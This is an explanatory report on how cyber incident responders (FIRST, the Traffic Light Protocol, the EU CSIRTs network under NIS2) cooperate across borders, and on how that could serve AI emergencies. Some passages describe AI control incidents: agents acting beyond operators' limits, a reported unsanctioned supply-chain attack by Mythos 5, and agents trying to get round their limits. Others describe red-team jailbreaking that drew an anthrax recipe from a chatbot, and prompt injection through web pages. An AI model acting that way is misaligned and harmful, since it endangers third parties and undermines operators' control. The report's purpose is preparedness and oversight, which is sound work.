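# International cyber incident response cooperation as a template for AI emergencies

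## What incident responders do and what an AI emergency is

International cyber incident response is the work that teams in different countries do together when a computer attack crosses borders. These teams are called computer security incident response teams, or CSIRTs (some call themselves CERTs), and they receive reports of attacks, analyse them and help to contain them. Governments run CSIRTs for whole countries, while companies and universities run them for their own networks. Many belong to a global association called FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. Over the years, CSIRTs have developed ways to share evidence, divide up analysis and sometimes lend each other staff. AI institutes, the government technical bodies that test advanced AI systems, are much younger. They know a good deal about testing models but have had little practice helping each other in an emergency.

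### One incident from start to finish

Suppose a CSIRT in Norway notices a computer at a Portuguese university trying thousands of passwords on Norwegian servers, and writes to the university's team. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises that organisations should take such messages seriously. Outsiders often notice an attack before the organisation whose computers are being used for it. The Norwegian team's message gives the Portuguese team a record of who saw what, when, and from which address.

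In the next step, triage, someone first checks whether there is an incident at all. US law, which the NIST guidance follows, defines an incident as an occurrence that endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that breaks or threatens to break security rules. By this definition, a stranger taking control of a university computer is an incident, but a mistyped password is only an event. Teams have more reports than people, so Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival. Teams instead rank them by factors such as how critical the machine is, how far the attacker has got and how easily the owner could recover. By the end of triage, the team has declared an incident, given it a priority and often put one person in charge of it.

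During analysis, the team works out what happened and why. In the Portuguese case, the team learns from the logs that the attacker exploited a vulnerability, or security weakness, in the university's remote-access software and left a small program behind. The team uses this to establish a timeline and root cause, and to list indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the program's file fingerprint or the address of the server it contacts. A hospital in Poland can search its own network for these indicators without knowing anything about the university. The university also has to search beyond the machines its team already suspects, because the attacker may still be at work on others.

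Containment stops the spread. The team disconnects the computer and blocks the server's address, usually before it fully understands the attack. It therefore helps to decide in advance how long a measure should last, such as hours for an emergency workaround and perhaps two weeks for a better one. Some teams let an attacker continue inside a closed-off environment to learn more. Nelson and colleagues warn that delaying containment in this way can be dangerous, and they want lawyers to consider the plan first. Once the attacker can do no further damage, the team deletes the program, shuts the stolen accounts and installs a patch, which changes the software to close the vulnerability.

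There may be no patch yet because the software's maker, say a firm in Canada, doesn't know about the flaw. In that case, the finder usually follows coordinated disclosure, telling those who can fix the flaw first and the public later, on an agreed schedule. Publishing immediately would reveal the flaw to attackers before anyone could fix it. When coordinated disclosure works, the patch and the public warning come out at about the same time.

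In recovery, the team checks its backups for the same indicators of compromise, restores systems from the clean ones, and watches the restored machines for a while. It declares the incident over when criteria it set beforehand are met, then writes an after-action report on the attack, the response and the lessons. NIST's 2012 model put the lessons in a separate phase at the end, which was reasonable when most incidents took a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the 2025 guidance recommends passing lessons on as soon as someone finds them. This matters a great deal to a team abroad, which needs the indicators on the first day but can wait months for the after-action report.

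By this point the incident has involved people in four countries, none of whom could give the others orders. Nelson and colleagues describe such partners as "usually peers without authority over each other", who choose to share information and may also pool resources. Tasking, or deciding who does what, therefore depends on agreement or volunteers. An AI institute that needed help from another country would be in the same position.

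### When an incident becomes a crisis

Technicians handle most incidents on their own. For the few that go further, the European Union has three levels of crisis management, described in *EU Cyber Crisis Management 2.0* by CERT-EU, the response team of the EU institutions. At the technical level, CSIRTs work on the attack itself and exchange findings through the CSIRTs network. At the operational level, EU-CyCLONe, a network of national cyber crisis authorities, assesses the consequences and proposes measures to limit them. At the political level, ministers of the member states coordinate the response in the Council of the EU and can, for instance, impose sanctions on the attackers.

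The Council of the European Union's *EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025) sets out the thresholds between an ordinary incident and a crisis. An incident is "large-scale" if the disruption exceeds one member state's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two. It becomes a cyber crisis if it stops the EU's internal market from working properly or seriously endangers public safety in several states. The Portuguese case crosses a border but meets neither test. If the same flaw let attackers shut down hospitals in five countries, the CSIRTs network would advise EU-CyCLONe that a large-scale incident might be under way, and EU-CyCLONe would pass the assessment to politicians.

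The levels need different people because the questions at each level differ. An analyst works out what a malicious program does. A crisis manager has to know which services will fail next week and which country is running out of staff, and a minister has to decide what to tell the public.

For AI, these levels exist only in part. IFP, a Washington think tank, described the American response in spring 2026 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. The White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. This political activity had little technical support. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. Political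 leaders have also taken the first steps between governments. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials announced plans for an incident line on AI risk before the September 2026 summit of Presidents Trump and Xi, though the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Such a line may help leaders avoid misreading each other, but it would do little to help an analyst in Seoul get a log file from California.

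### Three kinds of AI emergency

An AI emergency is an AI incident whose harm is spreading, or could spread, faster than one company or country can handle alone. As with the EU's definition of a large-scale incident, whether an incident qualifies depends on the responders' capacity as well as the harm. AI emergencies have three kinds of cause, which differ in where the evidence is and who can stop the damage.

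**People using AI to attack.** A criminal group might direct AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, against hospitals in several countries at once, breaking in faster than the hospitals can install patches. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A CSIRT would recognise most of what a real attack of this sort left behind, including broken-into machines, indicators and flaws in need of patches. The AI company would be new to the response. It may hold the attackers' account and a record of their instructions, and if it runs the model on its own servers, it can also cut them off.

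**A dangerous flaw in a widely used model.** In this case, someone finds a way past a model's safeguards that works for anyone who copies it. The New York Times watched a team at AISI send thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot, which the paper agreed not to name, until the chatbot produced a recipe for anthrax. The same team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The institute shares such findings with the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back, so a form of coordinated disclosure already exists for models. AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, so a gap counts as an emergency only when a working method is circulating and the company has no fix, or when millions of people already depend on the model and nobody can safely switch it off.

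In an **AI control incident**, AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that breach their operator's limits. This wording follows *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency issued in October 2026. (The guidance uses the term "SI control incidents" because "super intelligence" is the US administration's current term for AI.) For example, an agent assigned to test one program might break into another company's servers to finish faster. Real cases exist. In October 2026, AISI published a study of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which is an attack through software or services that others rely on.

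NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish cyber incidents, in which a computer system is the target, from control incidents, in which an AI system is the source. An incident can be both, as when an agent breaks into a stranger's server. But a control incident may involve no hacking. An agent could move machinery without permission, write to outsiders or make unauthorised payments. The agencies also define a near-miss as an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Cyber responders have no ready-made indicator for most of these events. A file fingerprint identifies a malicious program on any machine, but a misbehaving agent may be running exactly the software its operator installed.

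Under this definition, if an outsider hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them (prompt injection), the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the case is classed as people using AI to attack. Responders will seldom know at the start whether an agent was instructed. A company that sees an agent copying passwords at two in the morning may not learn until the following evening whether anybody told it to. An arrangement for mutual help would therefore start too late if it required everyone to agree on the category first.

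### The AI institutes and their network

The obvious candidates for giving that help already belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its current name in December 2025, when the members put the science of measurement at the centre of their work and the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China and India have institutes but are not members.

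The network works on measurement. In July 2026 its members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, which covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists further best practices as the next task, with particular attention to AI agents, and mentions no role in emergencies. Members also have national aims. NIST (2026) wrote in February that its AI centre would keep advocating for US interests in the network's discussions, and the centre's published tasks include guarding American technology against what NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Members could still help in a crisis, but one with such a task may hesitate to share evidence that a foreign regulator could use.

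One reason for AI institutes to help each other is that they have few staff. The New York Times put AISI at roughly 100 employees in May 2026, while AISI itself counts more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. That makes it one of the largest bodies of its kind in the world. Its American counterpart, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had less than a third of the staff and about a sixth of the money, according to Transformer's July news article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. IFP estimated that CAISI's assigned work would cost $84 million a year, against a budget of about $15 million, and that even with $26 million it could not work AI-specific incident response into industry standards. Institutes like these divide their staff among cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and other subjects. Even fewer people can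 read an agent's logs, and they cannot work around the clock. A network stretching from Australia to the United States could at least hand work on at the end of the day.

Access to models is scarcer than staff. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 without making it public, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing, and it published findings six days later. The other eight members of the network could not test it. Even AISI depends on the goodwill of companies because it has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not learn how the leading models were trained. In an emergency, one institute might have access to the model and another might have the right specialist, while the damage happens in a third country.

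Some parts of an arrangement for AI emergencies are already in place. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to share information, test a model together and explore staff exchanges. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes their aim of drawing on a "collective pool of expertise". France's institute advises evaluators who are short of time and computing power to work out first which decision the results will inform, then start with light tests, an approach a CSIRT would recognise as triage. The October guidance on control incidents carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, the set of markings cyber responders use to show how widely information may be shared.

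The institutes lack working-level arrangements for cooperation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls for cooperation that goes beyond high-level promises, including joint response playbooks and forums where analysts can coordinate. CSIRTs have both, along with years of experience of what goes wrong. The practical question is which of their practices would let a few small institutes in different countries pool their expertise within hours, and under what conditions. Those conditions include who would have to trust whom, who could ask for what, and what an AI company would have to hand over before outsiders could help.

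## FIRST: how response teams come to trust each other

The first CSIRT grew out of an emergency on the early internet, then mainly a US research network. On 2 November 1988 a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, began spreading to thousands of computers, overloading them until they could no longer pass on messages. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke 2020), a history of incident response up to the early 2000s, describes how computer scientists across the country spent two days phoning and emailing each other to stop it. They sometimes wondered whether a patch was really a virus, or whether the person on the line was really at MIT. They coped largely because they already knew each other. The worm's author turned out to be a graduate student, Robert Morris, who had meant it as a harmless experiment.

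DARPA, the US defence research agency that sponsored the internet, soon set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The Defense Department announced it on 6 December, and the first call came that night. By the end of the week its manager, Richard Pethia, had found four people to work there part-time. Some of the early staff had no experience of computer security. One engineer answered the phone, wrote down what callers told him and passed it to specialists, until an administrative assistant saw what he was doing and decided she could do it too. Callers didn't know these people, so they had to trust the centre itself. It gave them a phone number that someone would answer at any hour, which was a modest offer and easy to check.

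One response centre wasn't enough. In October 1989 the WANK worm (Worms Against Nuclear Killers) infected computers around the world on DECnet, a network separate from the internet. Scientists at different sites analysed it independently and made small errors, so they didn't realise they were all looking at the same worm. Responders later concluded that they would have reacted faster with a way to share information "among trusted individuals". According to FIRST's own history, response teams were already struggling with differences in language, time zone and working conventions.

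In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other teams formed the CERT System. Nine of the eleven were US government agencies, and the only foreign one was French. The name made CERT/CC sound like the center of the group, so in 1992 the group renamed itself FIRST.

New teams abroad often began after someone else complained. When two hackers in Denmark tried to get into NASA's computers, NASA contacted CERT/CC and the Danish computing centre that ran the network. The centre found the hackers with help from CERT/CC and the police, and the Danish research network got its own response team in the summer of 1991. In Australia, hackers used computers at three universities to attack American and European government sites. NASA was helping to pay for the country's internet connection, so the universities had reason to fear for their research funding if they failed to stop the attacks. When the Australian government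 refused them money for a response team, they started one anyway with very little money. Slayton and Clarke point out that CERT/CC helped such teams get started because hackers around the world were attacking American networks.

FIRST had 59 members in 1996, 42 of them American. FIRST (2017) counted 387 teams in 83 countries. *FIRST Membership*, a page by Monash University, one of the Australian members, now puts the membership at more than 695 in 105 countries. In 2024 FIRST advertised a network of over 700, including individual members as well as teams.

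### How a team joins

In FIRST's early years, a new team usually knew someone at a member team. Barbara Fraser of CERT/CC vouched for Germany's academic team shortly after meeting one of its founders at two conferences. The current procedure, which FIRST (2023) divides into fifteen steps, takes about seven months but still starts with a personal introduction. If the Portuguese university's team from the earlier example wanted to join, it would have to find two full members to sponsor it. FIRST advises candidates to approach teams they have worked with, so the Norwegian CSIRT that reported the password attack would be a natural choice. The main sponsor should come from outside the university.

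The team then scores itself against SIM3, the Security Incident Management Maturity Model, which covers a response team's organisation, people, tools and procedures. SIM3 grades each item from 0 to 4. Roughly speaking, at level 2 the team has written the item down, and at level 3 its head has formally approved it. FIRST sets a minimum for eleven items. Seven of them need level 3:

- the team's mandate
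- its constituency, meaning the people it serves
- its authority towards them
- its responsibilities towards them
- a description of its services
- a document that ties these five together
- a procedure for taking a problem to senior management

The other four need only level 2. They are a code of conduct, a staff of at least three (part-timers count), contact with other teams, and a process for handling confidential information.

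FIRST sets no minimum score for how others can reach a candidate team in an emergency, how fast the team responds or how it works with its peers. Even SIM3's standard for speed only requires a team to promise that a person will react to another CSIRT within two working days. The application form requires an emergency telephone number, but stating a maximum response time is optional. A team can therefore become a full member without promising to help anyone the same night, so AI institutes hoping to pool expertise within hours would have to agree on response times separately.

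Next, the main sponsor visits the candidate for a day, either in person or by video, but not by audio alone. *FIRST Site Visit Requirements and Assessment* by Ruefle, Rajnovic and colleagues (2020) gives the sponsor a long list of things to check, mostly to do with keeping other members' information confidential. They include who can open the storage room, how the team destroys old hard drives, and whether staff at a general helpdesk that uses the same incident-tracking system can read the CSIRT's cases. The sponsor also asks where the team's money comes from and how long it will last. According to Ruefle and colleagues, the visit only gives assurance that the team meets minimum standards, while trust "may develop with time and through interaction with other teams".

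The university's team must name two representatives and describe its services and its rules for handling information. Under the 2023 procedure, the team and its representatives can choose whether to supply keys for PGP, a system for encrypting and signing email, but the sponsor still discusses with the team how members use PGP. Keys mattered more under FIRST's older *Guidelines for the Membership Application Process*, which expected each team's representative to give colleagues a new shared key every quarter.

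Both sponsors then write letters of support. FIRST's template has them confirm that they have met the candidate, worked with it and explained the confidentiality rules. FIRST's secretariat and membership committee check the papers, and the secretariat sends the application to all member teams, which have about two weeks to object. If the candidate and its sponsors can't resolve an objection, the application fails. Otherwise, FIRST's board votes on it.

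Members pay an annual fee. Under FIRST's operational framework as of 2009, an elected steering committee reviewed the fee every year and could waive it for a member that donated at least as much. Members also paid all their own costs of taking part. An organisation that isn't a response team can now apply as an associate. FIRST asks these applicants for one sponsor and allows about two months for the application. An AI institute without its own response team would probably have to join this way and could not vote, since only full members can.

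The 2009 framework also set out how to remove a member. The steering committee had to begin proceedings against a team that broke the rules, failed to cooperate, contributed nothing to FIRST's goals or did not pay. It could suspend the team's access during the proceedings. Suspension and expulsion each required a vote of two-thirds of the whole committee, and the team had a right to reply before it was expelled. Restoring access took another two-thirds vote.

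### The Traffic Light Protocol

Once teams are in contact, the sender of a report needs some control over who else sees it. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) provides this through a label on each message. The National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre, a British government body, introduced the protocol in 1999. Organisations later used it in slightly different ways, and FIRST began to standardise it in 2015, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. The current version, 2.0, dates from August 2022. FIRST (2022) defines four labels and a stricter variant of one of them, AMBER.

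| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals to whom the source gives it; in a meeting, only the people present |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and among its clients, who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
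| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

"Clients" here means those who receive the organisation's cybersecurity services. A "community" is a group with common goals, practices and informal trust, and can be as large as all the cybersecurity practitioners in a country.

Suppose attackers break into a hospital in Oslo. The Norwegian CSIRT writes a report with the hospital's name and the indicators of compromise, marks it TLP:AMBER and sends it to the Portuguese university's team. That team may show it to the engineers who will search the university's network for the indicators, but not to everyone in the computing department. The team may also share the report with a teaching clinic whose computers it protects, because the clinic counts as a client, and the clinic may then search its own machines.

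The clinic now wants to forward the report to a company that maintains its servers. The company is the clinic's supplier, not its client, so AMBER doesn't cover it. Neither the clinic nor the university can loosen the label, because FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* standard requires explicit permission from the source, here the Norwegian CSIRT, for wider sharing. The Norwegians don't want the hospital's name shared that widely, so they remove it, mark the shorter version TLP:GREEN and let the clinic send that. The company may discuss the indicators with other security teams but may not post them on its website. Once secrecy no longer helps, the Norwegians can publish a TLP:CLEAR version.

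Strict labels protect the victim, but they can keep a warning from people who need it. If the original report had been marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT, it would have stopped at the university, and the clinic would have known nothing until someone got permission to share it. Under TLP:RED, the person who opened the email could not even have told the engineers.

TLP is not a contract, so its labels work only if people respect them. Teams that want a legal obligation can use non-disclosure agreements, and Ruefle and colleagues expect each team to have a policy on when it requires one. HKCERT's *New Traffic Light Protocol standard released after five years* reports that FIRST does not intend TLP to affect freedom of information laws, so a government body might have to release a report that its source had marked RED. Companies would want to know this before sending evidence to an AI institute.

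If the clinic posts the original report on its website, the hospital's name becomes public and the attackers learn which of their servers the Norwegians have found. The Norwegian CSIRT can't undo that, but it can stop sending reports to the university and warn other teams, which may also stop. Losing those reports is a serious penalty for a small team that depends on warnings from abroad. The sender may share the blame, though, because the standard makes the source responsible for ensuring recipients understand the labels.

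A FIRST member that shared information more widely than its label allowed could also lose its membership. The 2009 framework required members to respect the limits set by a report's source and barred them from passing on a report that carried no instructions. The 2023 admission procedure, however, strongly recommends that applicants support TLP but does not require it.

### Personal trust and formal rules

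Historians of standards have long argued over whether groups such as CSIRTs share information because they know each other or because they follow the same rules. Theodore Porter held that formal standards replaced personal trust as societies grew more anonymous. Other historians replied that standards still depend on people trusting each other. Slayton and Clarke tested both views on the history of CSIRTs, using documents and interviews with seventeen early leaders from the United States, Europe and Asia, and found some support for each.

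By the mid-1990s FIRST was growing too fast for all its members to know each other. A task force warned in 1997 that "maintaining 'trust'" would be "a major challenge". Some of its leaders tried to solve the problem with written standards. In 1998 they published guidelines under which each CSIRT would state publicly whom it served, what authority it had and how others could contact it securely. This helped, but a team could endorse the guidelines without following them.

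European teams therefore looked for a way to check. Their first attempt at closer cooperation, a coordination centre called EuroCERT, had closed in 1999 after two years. Some teams thought it too top-down, and teams disagreed about whether it should only pass on messages or help with incidents. In 2000 they started the less ambitious Trusted Introducer, which listed teams it recognised as legitimate and, for a fee, accredited those whose practices it had checked. By the end of 2001 it had listed 55 teams and accredited eight, and by 2006 the totals were 92 and 48.

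The scheme's success owed a lot to its designers' personal standing, not only to its formal rules. Don Stikvoort and Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, who designed it, had each helped to found a national academic CSIRT and were well known to the other teams. Their companies submitted the only bid to run the scheme and won every later round, apparently without serious competition. In effect, two teams that had never met could trust each other because both trusted Stikvoort and Kossakowski.

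The European training course for new responders, TRANSITS, had a similar history. The organisers kept it to two days because many employers wouldn't pay for more. Participants soon asked for more time to get to know each other, so the organisers added a social event on the Friday evening. One of the people behind the course estimates that at least half of Europe's incident responders have taken it. Ken van Wyk, an early member of CERT/CC, remembered that people spoke more openly at FIRST's smaller closed meetings than at the public conference, and went out to dinner afterwards. "Trust among the people slowly gets built up," he said.

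Trust often stayed regional, partly because most people who came to those meetings worked nearby and partly because of language. In 2003 the Asia-Pacific teams founded their own association, which translated between members' languages during incidents. That year Andrew Cormack, who had run Britain's academic CSIRT, wondered whether trust would scale beyond regional groups.

Slayton and Clarke relied heavily on the system's builders, who may remember friendships as more important than they were. The accreditation figures show how many teams wanted a certificate, but not whether those teams received more or better information. Still, the history suggests that formal checks work well for putting strangers in contact, while sharing sensitive material depends more on having worked together. If that is right, AI institutes that first meet during an emergency will have met too late to build the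 trust needed to share such material.

### Where FIRST's influence ends

FIRST can't order a member to do anything. Its description of its organisation states that it "exercises no authority" over how member teams organise themselves and operate. Under the 2009 framework, people taking part remained employees of their own organisations, and each team was responsible to its own constituents first. National CSIRTs in the EU have a legal duty to cooperate, but that comes from EU law. If the Portuguese team asks ten members for urgent help on a Saturday night, all ten may decline. FIRST could in theory expel them for failing to cooperate, but that wouldn't get the Portuguese team help in time.

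When the Melissa virus spread around the world in March 1999, FIRST asked its members how badly it had hit them. Compiling their answers into a global summary took almost four days. Kossakowski recalled that "most of the global map was blank". Communication is much faster today, and FIRST has members in many more countries, but each member still decides whether to answer.

Politics can also break contact between teams that were willing to cooperate. In September 2019, FIRST suspended the Chinese technology company Huawei. FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei* attributes the decision to legal advice after a change in US export rules. FIRST's executive director, Chris Gibson, said everyone should work to "limit the impact of sanctions or export regulations on incident responders". Huawei lost access to FIRST's automated sharing of information about malware, according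 to Android Authority's *HUAWEI suspended from global cyber-security forum, so what does this mean?* (2019).

Huawei still appears to be outside FIRST. The directory of TF-CSIRT, the European association of response teams, lists Huawei's FIRST status as "No Member since 02 Sep 2019" in an entry last changed in November 2025. The same entry shows that Huawei has been a full member of another group of response teams since 2021. It also gives an email address and an encryption key for the team that handles flaws in Huawei's products, so other response teams can still write to it directly about Huawei equipment, if their own countries' laws allow.

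Russian and Belarusian teams lost their access in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. One was the industrial response team of the security company Kaspersky, which had announced in November 2020 that the team had joined FIRST after a "rigorous assessment". Less than eighteen months later, the team received a letter of temporary suspension. Kaspersky ICS CERT objected in *Kaspersky's statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) that the decision called into question "the fundamental principle of trust". CovertAction Magazine, a partisan outlet that accuses FIRST of serving Washington, lists other suspended teams, including the Russian central bank's team and RU-CERT, which handles incidents for Russian internet users generally.

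It is unclear whether FIRST has since readmitted any of them. TF-CSIRT's directory entry for RU-CERT shows its European accreditation as suspended but still lists it as a full member of FIRST since 2002, though the FIRST listing may be out of date. Until the suspensions end, a CSIRT that traces an attack to a Russian server has to rely on its own contacts, if it has any.

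## The EU CSIRTs network: sharing analysis and escalating a crisis

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022) legally obliges national CSIRTs to cooperate. It is known as NIS2 because it replaced a 2016 directive on network and information security. NIS2 requires every member state to have at least one national CSIRT and brings those teams together in the CSIRTs network. It also requires hospitals, railways, power companies and many other organisations to report serious incidents. Like any directive, it takes effect through national laws. Member states had until October 2024 to pass them, and many were late.

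### The members and their duties

The network consists of the national CSIRTs and CERT-EU, the team of the EU's own institutions. The European Commission attends as an observer. ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, is the secretariat. It organises meetings, provides communication tools and helps the teams work together. A separate law, the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, also lets a country ask ENISA for expert help in assessing a serious incident.

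Article 15 of NIS2 sets out the network's tasks. In their routine work, the teams tell each other what they can do, exchange tools and news of threats, and agree on data formats so that one team's software can read another's indicators of compromise. In an emergency, a member that an incident may affect can ask the others to share and discuss what they know about it. A member that has found an incident in its own country can also ask for a coordinated response, which the network carries out "where possible". Other members can't make this request on that country's behalf, so a government that would rather handle an attack quietly can delay a coordinated response.

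NIS2 also requires national CSIRTs to help each other on request, as far as their capacity and skills allow, so a team whose only three malware analysts are busy at home can decline. The rules on availability are stricter. A national CSIRT must have enough staff to offer its services at all times, and callers must have several ways to contact it. A Portuguese team that phones its Polish counterpart on a Saturday night can expect an answer, although the Polish team may not have an analyst to spare. FIRST sets no such minimum availability for its members.

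Countries outside the EU can join some of the network's activities if they sign an international agreement with the EU. Each national CSIRT may also work directly with foreign counterparts, using the Traffic Light Protocol. Only two of the ten members of the AI institutes' network, France and the EU itself, are inside this legal system. The other eight would need their own agreements, which take far longer to negotiate than a working arrangement between two teams.

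### What a team may withhold

The duty to share has a large exception, because no member state has to supply information if disclosing it would harm its essential interests in national security, public security or defence. In practice the state usually makes that judgement, since the other members can't examine information they haven't seen. NIS2 also protects business secrets by letting authorities exchange confidential company information only where the directive requires it, and only as much as the purpose justifies. A CSIRT that reports an attack to another country must protect the victim's security and commercial interests.

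The 2016 directive also had a narrower exception, which let a CSIRT stay out of a discussion of an incident if taking part might harm the investigation. NIS2 dropped that exception but kept the general one on national security, which a government can apply to many more kinds of information.

Suppose attackers break into the computer systems of a railway that also carries military equipment. The national CSIRT might send the network the address of the attackers' server but withhold which lines had stopped. The other teams could still search for the address, so the secrecy would do little damage. Secrecy would do more damage if the analysts needed to know how the attackers had moved from the office computers to the signals.

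Evidence about AI agents may be harder to divide this way. A log of an agent's actions can contain the operator's instructions, a victim's passwords and clues about how the model works in the same few pages. An institute that removed everything sensitive might leave its partners too little to analyse.

### One attack and its deadlines

Suppose that at nine on a Monday morning a large hospital in Poland finds that attackers have locked its patient records. They got in through the same remote-access software they used to enter the Portuguese university in the earlier example. NIS2 covers most medium-sized and large organisations in the sectors it lists, including health. These organisations must report any incident that has caused or could cause severe disruption to their services, severe financial loss or considerable damage to other people.

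| Deadline | What the hospital sends to the Polish authorities |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. (24 hours) | An early warning, saying whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. (72 hours) | A notification with a first assessment of severity and impact, and any indicators of compromise it has |
| One month after the notification | A final report on what happened, the likely cause, the measures taken and any effects abroad |

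The early warning can be very short, because the EU's legislators wanted it to alert the CSIRT without taking people away from the response. The CSIRT should reply within 24 hours if possible, with initial feedback and, if the hospital wants it, advice on limiting the damage. The CSIRT can also ask for an interim report at any time. If the attack is still going on when the final report is due, the hospital sends a progress report instead, and sends the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

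These deadlines bind only the hospital. If the attack concerns two or more member states, the Polish authorities must tell the other affected countries and ENISA "without undue delay", but NIS2 doesn't set a limit in hours. The hospital could lawfully wait until Thursday to send its indicators, and the Portuguese team might receive them even later. The hospital could also send them on Monday, and a good CSIRT would ask it to. AI institutes that want to pool expertise within hours could copy the short first warning, but they would need a much earlier deadline and a rule for passing the warning abroad.

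The reports have also varied in format from country to country. On 26 May 2026 a group made up of member states, the Commission and ENISA adopted common templates for them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network and Information Security Cooperation Group adopted common templates for incident reporting* (2026). With a shared form, an analyst in Lisbon could find the affected software in a Polish report without first working out how the report is organised.

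This system covers AI companies only partly. NIS2 lists providers of cloud computing and data centres but not AI developers as such, and it defines an incident as an event that compromises data or the services of a computer system. An AI agent that makes unauthorised payments from an account it was allowed to use may not meet that definition. The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to report incidents, mainly to the Commission's AI Office. A CSIRT could therefore be investigating a break-in to servers while the AI Office has the report that explains it.

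### From analysts to ministers

By Tuesday evening, CSIRTs in Portugal, Spain, Italy and Greece have found the same attackers in their own hospitals. The Polish team asks the CSIRTs network for a coordinated response. The network writes its own rules of procedure and can move from routine exchange to an alert mode in which members stay in closer contact. One team might analyse the malicious program while another contacts the software's maker in Canada and the rest search for more victims. The directive doesn't assign these jobs, so the teams have to volunteer or agree. They did this in earlier emergencies, including WannaCry in 2017 and Log4Shell in 2021.

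EU-CyCLONe, the network of national crisis authorities, is responsible for finding out how many operations the hospitals can postpone and whether blood supplies will last. Member states launched it in September 2020, and NIS2 gave it a legal basis two years later. ENISA is the secretariat for both EU-CyCLONe and the CSIRTs network, which should make it easier to pass information between them. The Commission is normally an observer, but becomes a full participant when a large-scale incident is likely to have a significant impact on the sectors NIS2 covers.

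EU-CyCLONe also advises politicians. If the hospital attacks became a crisis, the country then chairing the Council of the EU could activate the Integrated Political Crisis Response, the Council's procedure for emergencies of any kind. The procedure has a lighter form, in which the EU institutions write joint reports so that all governments work from the same facts, and a full form, in which the chair also calls emergency meetings to prepare decisions. Each country would still run its own hospitals and direct its own responders.

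The 2025 Cyber Blueprint from the Council of the European Union describes how these levels should work together. The Council adopted it as a non-binding recommendation, so a government that ignored it in a crisis would break no law unless it also breached NIS2. For a similar arrangement on AI, a recommendation has the advantage that governments can agree on it faster than on a treaty and can change it after an exercise shows that some part doesn't work.

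### The threshold for a large-scale incident

The blueprint takes its definition of a large-scale incident from NIS2, and the hospital attack meets it because it has seriously affected five countries. An attack on a single country qualifies only if it exceeds that country's capacity to respond, so the same attack might be large-scale in Malta and ordinary in Germany, which has more responders. This makes sense if the purpose of the label is to bring help, since Malta would need it sooner. But a government has to admit it is overwhelmed before an attack on its country alone can qualify, and some governments may be slow to do so.

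The definition applies to each incident separately. Bendiek and Hemmelskamp (2026), in *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, a review by the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), point out that many attacks stay below the threshold but have a cumulative effect. A group that stole passwords from one town hall a week, moving to a different country each time, might never cause a large-scale incident, but after a year it could have access to fifty local governments.

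Most recorded incidents are small. ENISA's latest annual threat report analysed 8,257 incidents from 2025, according to Muncaster (2026), in *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident*. Low-impact denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, made up 51% of them, and geopolitical tensions were the main motive. These numbers are less alarming than they look, because a thousand ten-minute website outages may do little lasting harm. Repeated password theft or slow preparation for sabotage would worry a defender more, but a count of incidents doesn't distinguish well between harmless repetition and a campaign.

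NIS2 does offer some ways to spot a campaign. Organisations can voluntarily report near-misses and incidents too small to require reporting. Each country also sends ENISA an anonymised summary of the reports it has received every three months, and ENISA shares its findings with the CSIRTs network every six months. This is useful for planning but very slow for stopping an attacker. An analyst who noticed the town hall thefts as they happened would have to raise them with the network directly.

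The same problem could arise with AI agents. Agents based on the same model might try to get round their limits at ten companies, and each company might stop its agent and treat the event as a minor fault. None of these events would be an emergency on its own. An AI institute could recognise the common cause only if the companies reported such near-misses to it and it compared the reports within days.

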